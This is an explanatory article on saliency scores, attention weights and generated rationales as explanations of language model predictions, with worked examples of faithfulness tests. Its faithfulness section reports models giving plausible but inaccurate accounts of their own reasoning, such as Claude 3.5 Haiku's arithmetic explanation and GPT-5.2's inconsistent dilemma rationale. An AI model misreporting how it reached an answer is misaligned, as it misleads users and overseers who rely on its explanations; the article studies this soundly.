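# Saliency scores, attention weights and generated rationales as explanations of language model predictions, and how reliable they are

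## Three ways to explain a single prediction, and what makes an explanation faithful

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns either a label for that text or more text. It computes its output using millions or billions of numerical parameters, and reading those parameters does not tell a person why the model produced that output. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) therefore use saliency scores, attention weights and rationales to explain individual predictions. Developers use these explanations to find errors or to detect when a model relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. People who have to act on a prediction use them to decide whether to rely on it. An explanation that misdescribes the model can mislead both groups.

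*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey by Sun, Yang and colleagues, uses the example of a film review, "the movie is fantastic", which a sentiment model labels positive. The table shows what each kind of method might return for this review. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Method | Explanation of the label "positive" |
|---|---|
| Saliency scores | the 0.1, movie 0.3, is −0.1, fantastic 2.4 |
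| Attention weights | the 0.04, movie 0.11, is 0.04, fantastic 0.81 |
| Extractive rationale | "fantastic" |
| Free-text rationale | "Fantastic" is a strongly positive word, and no negation reverses it. |

A saliency method scores each word by how much it mattered to the label. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with stronger colours for larger scores. A negative score means the word counted against the label, as "is" does slightly in the table. Attention weights make a similar-looking heat map, but they are numbers the model itself uses to compute its prediction. They lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they cannot mark a word as evidence against the label.

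A rationale is evidence that the model gives along with its answer. An extractive rationale is an excerpt from the input, and a free-text rationale is a sentence that the model writes. Sun and colleagues justify free-text rationales on the grounds that highlighting "fantastic" in a review doesn't explain why that word matters. A free-text rationale can also mention the absence of a negation, which a highlight can't show because there is no word to mark.

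### What the model computes

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Successive layers turn the embeddings into new lists of numbers, called hidden states, which can combine information from several positions in the text. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the film review gets a logit of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05.

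A classifier makes one prediction, choosing from a short fixed list of labels. A model that generates text chooses a token from its whole vocabulary, adds it to the text and runs again. Explaining a fifty-token answer therefore means explaining fifty predictions, and the input to each one includes the tokens the model has already written.

Attention is a step inside the network that forms a weighted average. Write h_i for the hidden state at position i. The model computes a score for each position, for example by multiplying h_i with the hidden state it is currently working on, and a softmax over the scores gives the attention weights:

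a_i = softmax(score_i) = exp(score_i) / Σ_j exp(score_j)

c = Σ_i a_i h_i

The rest of the network receives the vector c. Scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3 for the four words of the review give the weights in the table, so the hidden state at "fantastic" gets 81% of the weight in the average.

That figure may not reflect how important the word is, because h_i belongs to a position and may already carry information from neighbouring words, and the layers after the attention step can amplify or discard what c contains. A transformer, the design behind current large language models, also computes many such averages in parallel in every layer, so there is no single set of weights to read. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions at all, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews that debate.

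### Where these methods sit among others

Sun and colleagues divide explanation methods by where they look for the cause of a prediction. Training-based methods trace it to the examples the model learned from. One such method, the influence function, estimates how a prediction would change if a particular training example had been given slightly more weight during training. Test-based methods look for the part of the current input (the "test" input) that is responsible for the prediction. Saliency scores, attention weights and rationales are all test-based.

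The part responsible for a prediction can be longer than one word. In another of the review's examples, "the movie is fascinating", the word "fascinating" is responsible for the prediction. Adding "not" before it changes the responsible part to "not fascinating".

For the film review, a test-based method singles out "fantastic", whereas a training-based method looks for the training sentences from which the model learned to associate the word with praise. Hybrid methods first find the salient part of the input and then search for the training examples that made it salient. For the input "i loved it!", one hybrid method applied to BERT, a widely used transformer, returned training sentences that included "i loved this film".

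The review also divides methods by when the explanation is introduced. With a post-hoc method, developers apply a separate procedure after training the model. Saliency scores work this way, so they can explain an existing model without changing its accuracy. With a joint method, developers train the part that provides the explanation together with the model. Sun and colleagues put attention in this group, along with most methods that generate rationales.

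Other surveys classify explanations differently. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, call an explanation post-hoc if it is produced after the prediction, and they include the analysis of attention in that category. Attention can reasonably be classified either way, because the weights are part of the model but people interpret them as measures of importance afterwards. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, group extractive rationales with saliency and attention, because all three identify important pieces of the input, and keep free-text explanations separate.

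Large language models fit the 2021 division into post-hoc and joint methods less well, because a user can ask such a model why it gave an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, needs neither the outside procedure of a post-hoc method nor the component that a joint method trains to explain a particular task. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the model writes the explanation by the same process that produced the answer, without access to information about that process.

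Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation built into a model can't be assumed to be more faithful than one that an outside tool reconstructs. They regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, which was called inherently interpretable before experiments cast doubt on that claim.

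### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two, but an explanation can have either without the other.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the rough size of the sum and the other to work out its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation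 is plausible and describes a correct way to add, but it does not match the calculation the researchers had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

Behaviour alone can also expose a mismatch. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. The researchers then swapped the genders. The principle applies equally to the new case, but the model chose to swerve into the men. This reversal might be chance, because the researchers took only one output per question and a model's answer can vary between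 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes chance less likely but does not rule it out.

These errors matter most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

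An implausible explanation is also ambiguous. Suppose that a heat map for "the movie is fantastic" puts most of its colour on "the". Lyu and colleagues point out that in cases like this the model may rely on the uninformative word, perhaps because of an accidental regularity in its training data, or it may rely on "fantastic" and the heat map may be wrong. Inspecting the map more closely will not determine which is true. A developer who discards the map because it looks odd therefore risks discarding accurate evidence of a defect in the model.

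An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system perform better because the more appealing heat maps accompany correct answers, but none of the maps show what the model used. The system would still score well in an experiment that measured only people's performance.

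Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flaw. They also object to the common practice of scoring an explanation by its similarity to a human-written one, because people often give different but equally valid reasons for the same judgement, especially on subjective questions such as whether a post is hate speech.

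### Why every test of faithfulness is indirect

Researchers can measure an explanation's plausibility by asking people, but not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Knowing the correct answer to the task does not help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show how the model went wrong, and may therefore look like a bad argument.

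A developer can inspect every parameter of a model. As an extreme case, Lyu and colleagues note that a copy of all the weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but useless to any reader. Researchers lack a short description in human terms that they already know to be true and could use to check other explanations. Tracing a model's internal activity comes closer to supplying one, but Anthropic reports that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The addition example is strong evidence, though it also depends on a tool that makes errors.

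Tests of faithfulness therefore measure proxies, which should go along with faithfulness. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Jingyi Sun (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier identified three assumptions behind the tests in use, without endorsing those assumptions.

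The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this is true, a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs must be unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption using the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same ordered list but reach it by different steps.

Many robustness tests depend on the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation that changes a lot when the input barely changes and the output stays the same is evidence against the explanation method. With large language models, it is hard to tell which inputs are similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that removing a comma can change the output, so two prompts that look alike to a person may not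 be alike for the model.

Heat maps rest on the linearity assumption, the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This assumption also justifies the erasure test, in which researchers remove the words that a saliency map ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. But words don't always contribute independently. In "not fascinating", for example, the effect of "fascinating" depends on the "not" before it. The test is also harder to interpret with large models, which may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. The explanation may have identified the wrong words, or the model may have fallen back on what it learned in training once the words were missing.

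Erasure can't be applied directly to a written reason, because the reason is not part of the input. Tests of self-explanations more often change the input and check whether the explanation accounts for the change in the answer. Mayne and colleagues base their working definition on this idea, calling an explanation faithful if reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Anyone can check this without access to the model's internals. However, the definition is looser than the original one, since a rule of thumb could predict a model's behaviour well without describing how the model works.

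*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects the model's decision process. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the model writes the reasoning before it answers. An explanation written after the answer can still accurately describe how the model reached it.

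Most of these tests are better at showing that a method is unfaithful than at showing that it is faithful. A method that fails a sound test is unfaithful in at least that case, but one that passes has only met a necessary condition and may fail another test. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that repeatedly proving methods unfaithful would achieve little, because every explanation simplifies, so there will always be some input for which what it left out matters. They proposed grading faithfulness instead, so that a method could be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others.

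Researchers have begun to test whether the metrics used to measure faithfulness are themselves reliable. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses pairs of explanations in which one is more faithful than the other, and counts how often a metric gives the more faithful one the higher score. Ordinary models do not come with such pairs, so the framework uses models that researchers have deliberately edited.

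## Computing a saliency score for each input token

A saliency method starts with one number f(x) from the model's output for an input x, usually the logit or probability of the predicted label. It then scores each input token by how much the token contributed to f(x). Methods define contribution differently, so they can give the same token very different scores.

A small function makes the differences easy to check by hand. Let x1 and x2 stand for two words of praise in a film review, "fantastic" and "superb". Each has the value 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The output for the label "positive" is

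f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

Either word alone gives the full output of 1, and adding the other doesn't change it. The review contains both words, so the input is (1, 1). Most methods compare the input with a baseline, a neutral input that represents the absence of information. Here the baseline is (0, 0), a review with neither word, and its output is 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network that computes this function to show how simple saliency methods fail.

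### Gradients

The gradient measures how fast f(x) changes when an embedding changes slightly. Training software already computes gradients, so a developer can get one for every token from one forward run of the model and one backward pass, however long the text is. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), researchers borrowed this method from work on images and applied it to word embeddings. It treats the model as a straight line near the input:

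f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + Δ · ∇f(x)

An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and each one has its own derivative. The gradient norm combines them into a single score for token i, where d runs over the dimensions:

score_i = √( Σ_d (∂f/∂x_i,d)² )

In the two-word example, both scores are 0. The sum x1 + x2 is 2, and the output stays at 1 until the sum falls below 1, so a slight change to either word has no effect. Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation. The zeros correctly describe how the model responds to slight changes, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the model ignored both words.

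Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself:

score_i = Σ_d x_i,d × ∂f/∂x_i,d

Gradient times input estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding were set to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant along the way. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with two investments that return a total of 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would have the most effect in the second investment. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested shows that the first contributed $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000.

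The two answers are exact for investments because the formula is linear. In the two-word example, the slope at the input is 0, so gradient times input also gives both words a score of 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

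score_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. In the example, it passes through the points (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each word is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 from there on, so it averages 0.5 and each word gets a score of 0.5.

These scores add up to 1, which is the amount by which the output rose. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

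Σ_i score_i = f(x) − f(x′)

This property follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise. Gradient times input does not satisfy it here, because its scores add up to 0.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, and completeness provides a check on the approximation. With five steps in the example, the gradient is 1 at α = 0.2 and 0.4 and is 0 at 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each word then gets 0.4, and the total of 0.8 does not match the change in the model's output, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

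Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the words. A path that first adds "fantastic" and then adds "superb" would give scores of 1 and 0, which also add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) responded with new sets of axioms that single out the method. Such proofs show which method follows from a set of requirements, but they can't show that those requirements are the right ones for a developer's question.

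### Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time and runs the model again:

score_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Removing one word at a time needs no access to gradients, but a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model. In the example, removing "fantastic" leaves "superb", and the output stays at 1. Removing "superb" instead also leaves the output at 1, so both words score 0.

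Practitioners still use this method. *AISA* (2026), a system that classifies written narratives about safety in highway construction, uses it to show which words influenced a prediction, and treats a score near zero as a sign that the prediction did not depend on the word. This interpretation can be wrong. In the two-word example, both words get 0 even though the prediction depends entirely on the two together.

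Removing several words at once would reveal this. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) uses reinforcement learning to train a second model to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. In the example, that set contains both words. This search is harder than leave-one-out because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional word in the input.

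LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier, including ones without gradients. Let z_i be 1 if a shortened text keeps word i and 0 if it doesn't. LIME looks for a linear function

g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i z_i

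that minimises the squared error Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))². The weight π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original, and w_i is the score of word i. LIME also limits how many words may have a score other than zero, so that a person can read the result.

The two-word review has only four versions, and the output is 0 for the version with neither word and 1 for the other three. If all four versions have equal weight, the best fit gives each word a score of 0.5 and sets w_0 to 0.25. This fit misses each output by 0.25. If the full review has weight 1, each one-word review 0.5 and the empty review 0.1, each word's score falls to 0.2. The scores approach 0 as the weight of the empty review does, because the output is the same in the other three versions. The scores therefore depend on how the user defines "close".

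Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear fit may fail if the model is far from linear even near the input, and they suggest reporting the size of the error with the explanation. LIME can still be useful for finding faults. They applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

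How long LIME takes depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a large image network's prediction took about ten minutes.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a text, they measure how much the output rises when a word joins each possible set S of the other words, and take a weighted average:

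score_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

This is the same as adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging each word's effect. In each of the example's two orders, the first word raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each word comes first once, so each gets 0.5.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values used in this way. It proved that, among methods that express the output as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two further conditions: an absent word gets a score of 0, and a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. The proof assumes that the user has already decided what removing a word means.

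Computing Shapley values exactly for n words takes up to 2ⁿ runs of the model, which is over a million for twenty words. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, uses LIME's regression with different weights. It gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, so the fitted line must match the model at both. In the example, this makes w_0 equal 0 and gives each word 0.5, so the fit has no error on the full review, unlike LIME's.

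Practical versions of SHAP also assume that words occur independently. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial text as the model's average output over the words that could fill the gaps, weighted by how likely each is given the remaining words. After "San", the missing word is probably "Francisco", but a version that assumes independence ignores "San" and may fill the gap with any word.

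Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the two-word example but not in general. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give 0.5 to each, because the output stays at 0 unless both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. They object instead to the amount of computation Shapley values require and to running the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in its training data.

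### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then repeats this until it reaches the input. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j in the later layer, and z_ij is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j. Software adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) designed the method for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and *What is relevant in a text document?* applies it to text classifiers. The method requires one forward pass and one backward pass.

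Bach and colleagues required the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, but noted that many rules meet this condition. The result can also depend on how a network computes its function. Suppose a single neuron adds x1 and x2 and caps the sum at 1. The two words contributed equally to the sum, so LRP divides the output of 1 equally, assigning 0.5 to each.

A second network could compute the same function in two steps, h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) and f = 1 − h. At the input (1, 1), h is 0, so the whole output comes from the constant 1. LRP assigns all the relevance to that constant and 0 to each word. This agrees with a proof by Ancona and colleagues that the standard LRP rule equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear step is max(0, z).

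Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two models that compute the same function should get the same explanation, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values meet this requirement because they use only the function's outputs or gradients.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar problem to the multiplications inside attention. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, this gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first.

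You et al. also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants. On BERT with short film-review sentences, CP-LRP scores had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had correlations of −0.05 on the short sentences and 0.00 on the longer reviews. You et al. use leave-one-out as the reference for a word's true importance, but the two-word example shows that another method can disagree with it without being wrong. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence against integrated gradients.

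Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it explains the difference between the output and the output for a baseline. At each step in the network, it replaces the gradient with a multiplier, which is the change in the step's result divided by the change in its input. In the two-step network, replacing the baseline (0, 0) with the input (1, 1) changes 1 − x1 − x2 from 1 to −1 and h from 1 to 0. The multiplier for the step from 1 − x1 − x2 to h is therefore −1 / −2 = 0.5. The multipliers for the steps before and after it are both −1, so each word gets −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5.

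DeepLIFT needs one extra forward run for the baseline and takes much less computation than integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that the two usually gave very similar scores, except in networks that multiply signals together, where DeepLIFT can lose completeness. They observed this in the LSTM, an older type of language network that reads text word by word. DeepLIFT can also lose completeness in transformers, since attention multiplies its weights by other values that depend on the input.

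### What each answer is a correct answer to

The table lists how much computation each method needs for a text of n tokens and the score it gives each word in the example.

| Method | Cost | Score of each word | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward run, 1 backward pass | 0 | How strongly does the output react to a slight change in the word? |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward run, 1 backward pass | 0 | How far would the output fall if the present slope held until the embedding was zero? |
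| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward runs and backward passes | 0.5 | How much does the word add while all words move together from baseline to input? |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward runs | 0 | How far does the output fall if only this word is missing? |
| LIME | 1 forward run per sample, often 1,000 or more | 0 to 0.5 | How much does the word add in the best linear fit near the input? |
| Shapley values | up to 2ⁿ forward runs, fewer with sampling | 0.5 | How much does the word add on average over all orders? |
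| LRP | 1 forward run, 1 backward pass | 0 or 0.5 | What share of the output reaches the word under the chosen rule? |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward runs, 1 backward pass | 0.5 | What share of the change from the baseline reaches the word? |

No pair of scores can fully describe this function. Removing either word alone leaves the output unchanged, so each score should be 0, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the scores should add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied can match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs unless the model behaves linearly, in which case those methods all give the same scores. Their very shallow network for film reviews, in which each word contributed almost independently of its context, came close to this case.

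A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous. Three models might all output 1 when both words are present and 0 when neither is. In the first, either word is enough for an output of 1. In the second, each word adds half, so the output is (x1 + x2) / 2. In the third, both words are necessary, and the output is x1 × x2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each word 0.5 in all three models, but leave-one-out gives each word 0 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third. A developer who computes both kinds of score can therefore tell redundant words from words that must both be present, at least in a case this simple.

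### Choosing the baseline input

Integrated gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline, because they explain the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If the baseline review in the example already contained "fantastic", its output would be 1, the same as for the real input. Integrated gradients would then give both words a score of 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no information and for which the model's output is near zero. They use a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text, although no word has such an embedding. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so the zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Other candidates are the average embedding, the padding token that fills up short texts, and the mask token that BERT and similar models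 learn to replace with a suitable word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists all four as options for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

Some measurements favour the mask token as the baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tested a model on texts made up only of mask tokens or only of padding. At a length of 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding. For a single token it was 1.36 and 1.40, so neither was neutral in very short texts. The paper suggests that padding does worse because training may have altered its embedding. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) also recommends the mask, but for the opposite reason, that padding is untrained and might lie close to some words by accident. The reason for preferring the mask therefore remains unclear.

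Models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes zero embeddings and padding as out-of-distribution for these models, meaning unlike the inputs they were trained on. The models never learned to treat either as missing information.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured how much the choice matters. They added texts with an invented token to the training data and let that token alone determine the label. They could then count how often a method ranked the token first. For integrated gradients on BERT, computed from logits, the results were:

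| Baseline | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 29% | 59% |
| Mask token | 71% | 99% |
| Padding token | 79% | 28% |

Padding was the best baseline on one dataset and the worst on the other. With the zero baseline, integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input, though it took at least a hundred times as much computation. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gaps between baselines are large.

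A user who has no clear reason to prefer one baseline can average the scores from several. Shrikumar and colleagues did this for DNA sequences, using repeated shuffles of each sequence as the baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes general versions of this averaging for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output across the baselines.

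The path from the baseline causes another problem for text, because a point halfway between two embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) keeps the path close to real words. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask to its real value and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In the two-word example, both words again score 0, because the output is already 1 when the other word is present.

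### Deleting or masking a token

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP all need a way to remove a word. Deleting it shifts the position of every later word and can leave an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing it with another token keeps the positions, but the substitute itself may affect the model's output. You et al. instead left the word in place and prevented the attention layers from attending to it.

Bastings and colleagues compared ways for LIME to remove tokens from BERT's input. In one test, two invented tokens together determined the label. With 3,000 samples, LIME ranked 88% of these tokens in the top two places when it replaced removed tokens with the token for unknown words, and 62% when it used the mask. Deleting tokens did worse on average than replacing them. The researchers suspect that the mask did worse because it appears in BERT's first stage of training but not when developers adapt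 the model to a task. The mask gave good results as a baseline for integrated gradients, but that method moves gradually away from a text of masks, whereas LIME mixes masks with real words.

### Combining dimensions and keeping the sign

Gradient methods produce a number for each dimension of a word's embedding, but users want one number per word, and the way the numbers are combined can change the result. Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, with gradients of 3 and −3. The norm is about 4.2, which suggests the word is important. The mean is 0 because the two values cancel, which suggests the word is irrelevant. If the embedding is (1, 2), gradient times input gives 3 − 6 = −3, which suggests the word is evidence against the label.

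This choice had a larger effect than any other in the tests by Bastings and colleagues. On BERT with short sentences, the gradient norm ranked the single invented token first 99% of the time, and the mean did so about 42% of the time. Gradient times input did so 29% of the time on BERT but 100% on an LSTM. On the LSTM, the gradient norm scored about 95% when one token determined the label, but about 50% when two did. A combination that works for one model may therefore fail for another, so a developer can't assume a published recommendation will carry over.

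The norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the label from one that counts against it. Some researchers have rejected the norm for this reason, although it was better than any signed method at finding the invented tokens in BERT. Gradient times input keeps the sign unless the user takes the absolute value, as Sun and colleagues do in their formula for word scores.

The meaning of a score's sign also depends on the zero point. Bach and colleagues measure relevance from the point where the classifier is most uncertain, so a negative score means evidence against the label. In a method with a baseline, a negative score means that the word lowered the output compared with the baseline. The sign can also depend on whether the output is a probability or a logit. The probability of "positive" falls when the logit of "negative" rises, so a word can have a negative score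 for the probability without affecting the logit of "positive". Ancona and colleagues found that gradient methods often got the sign wrong on a large image network, though they did better on simple models. Leave-one-out can check the signs of a few important words with little compute, because removing a word that counts against the label should raise the output.

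## Saliency scores for models that generate text

A classifier makes one prediction for each input, but a model that writes text makes one for every token. A user who wants a saliency map therefore has to choose which of these predictions the scores explain, and whether tokens the model generated can also receive scores. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token only from the tokens before it.

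### Choosing the output to explain

Let x be the prompt and y_t the token that the model produced at step t. Write z(y_t) and p(y_t) for that token's logit and probability, given the prompt and the tokens already written. Users commonly choose one of three targets:

One token: f = z(y_t)

Whole response: f = Σ_t log p(y_t)

Contrast: f = z(y_t) − z(y_f)

Here y_f is the foil, a token the model could have produced instead. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out all work with any of these targets.

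*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows why it matters whether saliency scores explain a predicted word alone or contrast it with an alternative, called the foil. GPT-2, an early decoder-only model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, which here is "from". That word rules out verbs without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". Contrastive scores highlight "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

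The table uses invented leave-one-out numbers to show how this happens. The first three columns show how much each verb's logit falls when one word is removed, and the last two show the contrastive scores.

| Missing word | barking | crying | walking | barking, not crying | barking, not walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

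"From" supports all three verbs equally, so it drops out of both contrasts.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on sentence pairs in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". On GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive scores identified such evidence better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random ones. The advantage usually grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. This test assumes that the model relies on the same word as the grammar rule, which may not be true. In a separate experiment, contrastive explanations also helped people predict which of two words the model preferred. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) also explains the logit difference, using a method that splits it into contributions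 from each token.

A log-probability already contains a contrast, because the softmax compares each token with the whole vocabulary:

∇ log p(y) = ∇z(y) − Σ_v p(v) ∇z(v)

A word that raises every logit equally doesn't change the log-probability, so it gets no credit when the log-probability is the quantity being explained. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested how much the choice of quantity matters, using integrated gradients on 120 factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model. The rankings of prompt tokens for the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57, and those for the probability and the log-probability had a correlation of 0.47. At a single point, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by a constant factor and would rank tokens identically, but integrated gradients averages over a path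 along which the probability changes.

### Credit for words the model has already written

Nguyen also gives an example in which a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive a score, the French words stay in the input but the method doesn't vary them, and most of the credit goes to "black". Both sets of scores can be accurate, because the first explains the choice of "noir" using all the earlier tokens and the second explains what the prompt added.

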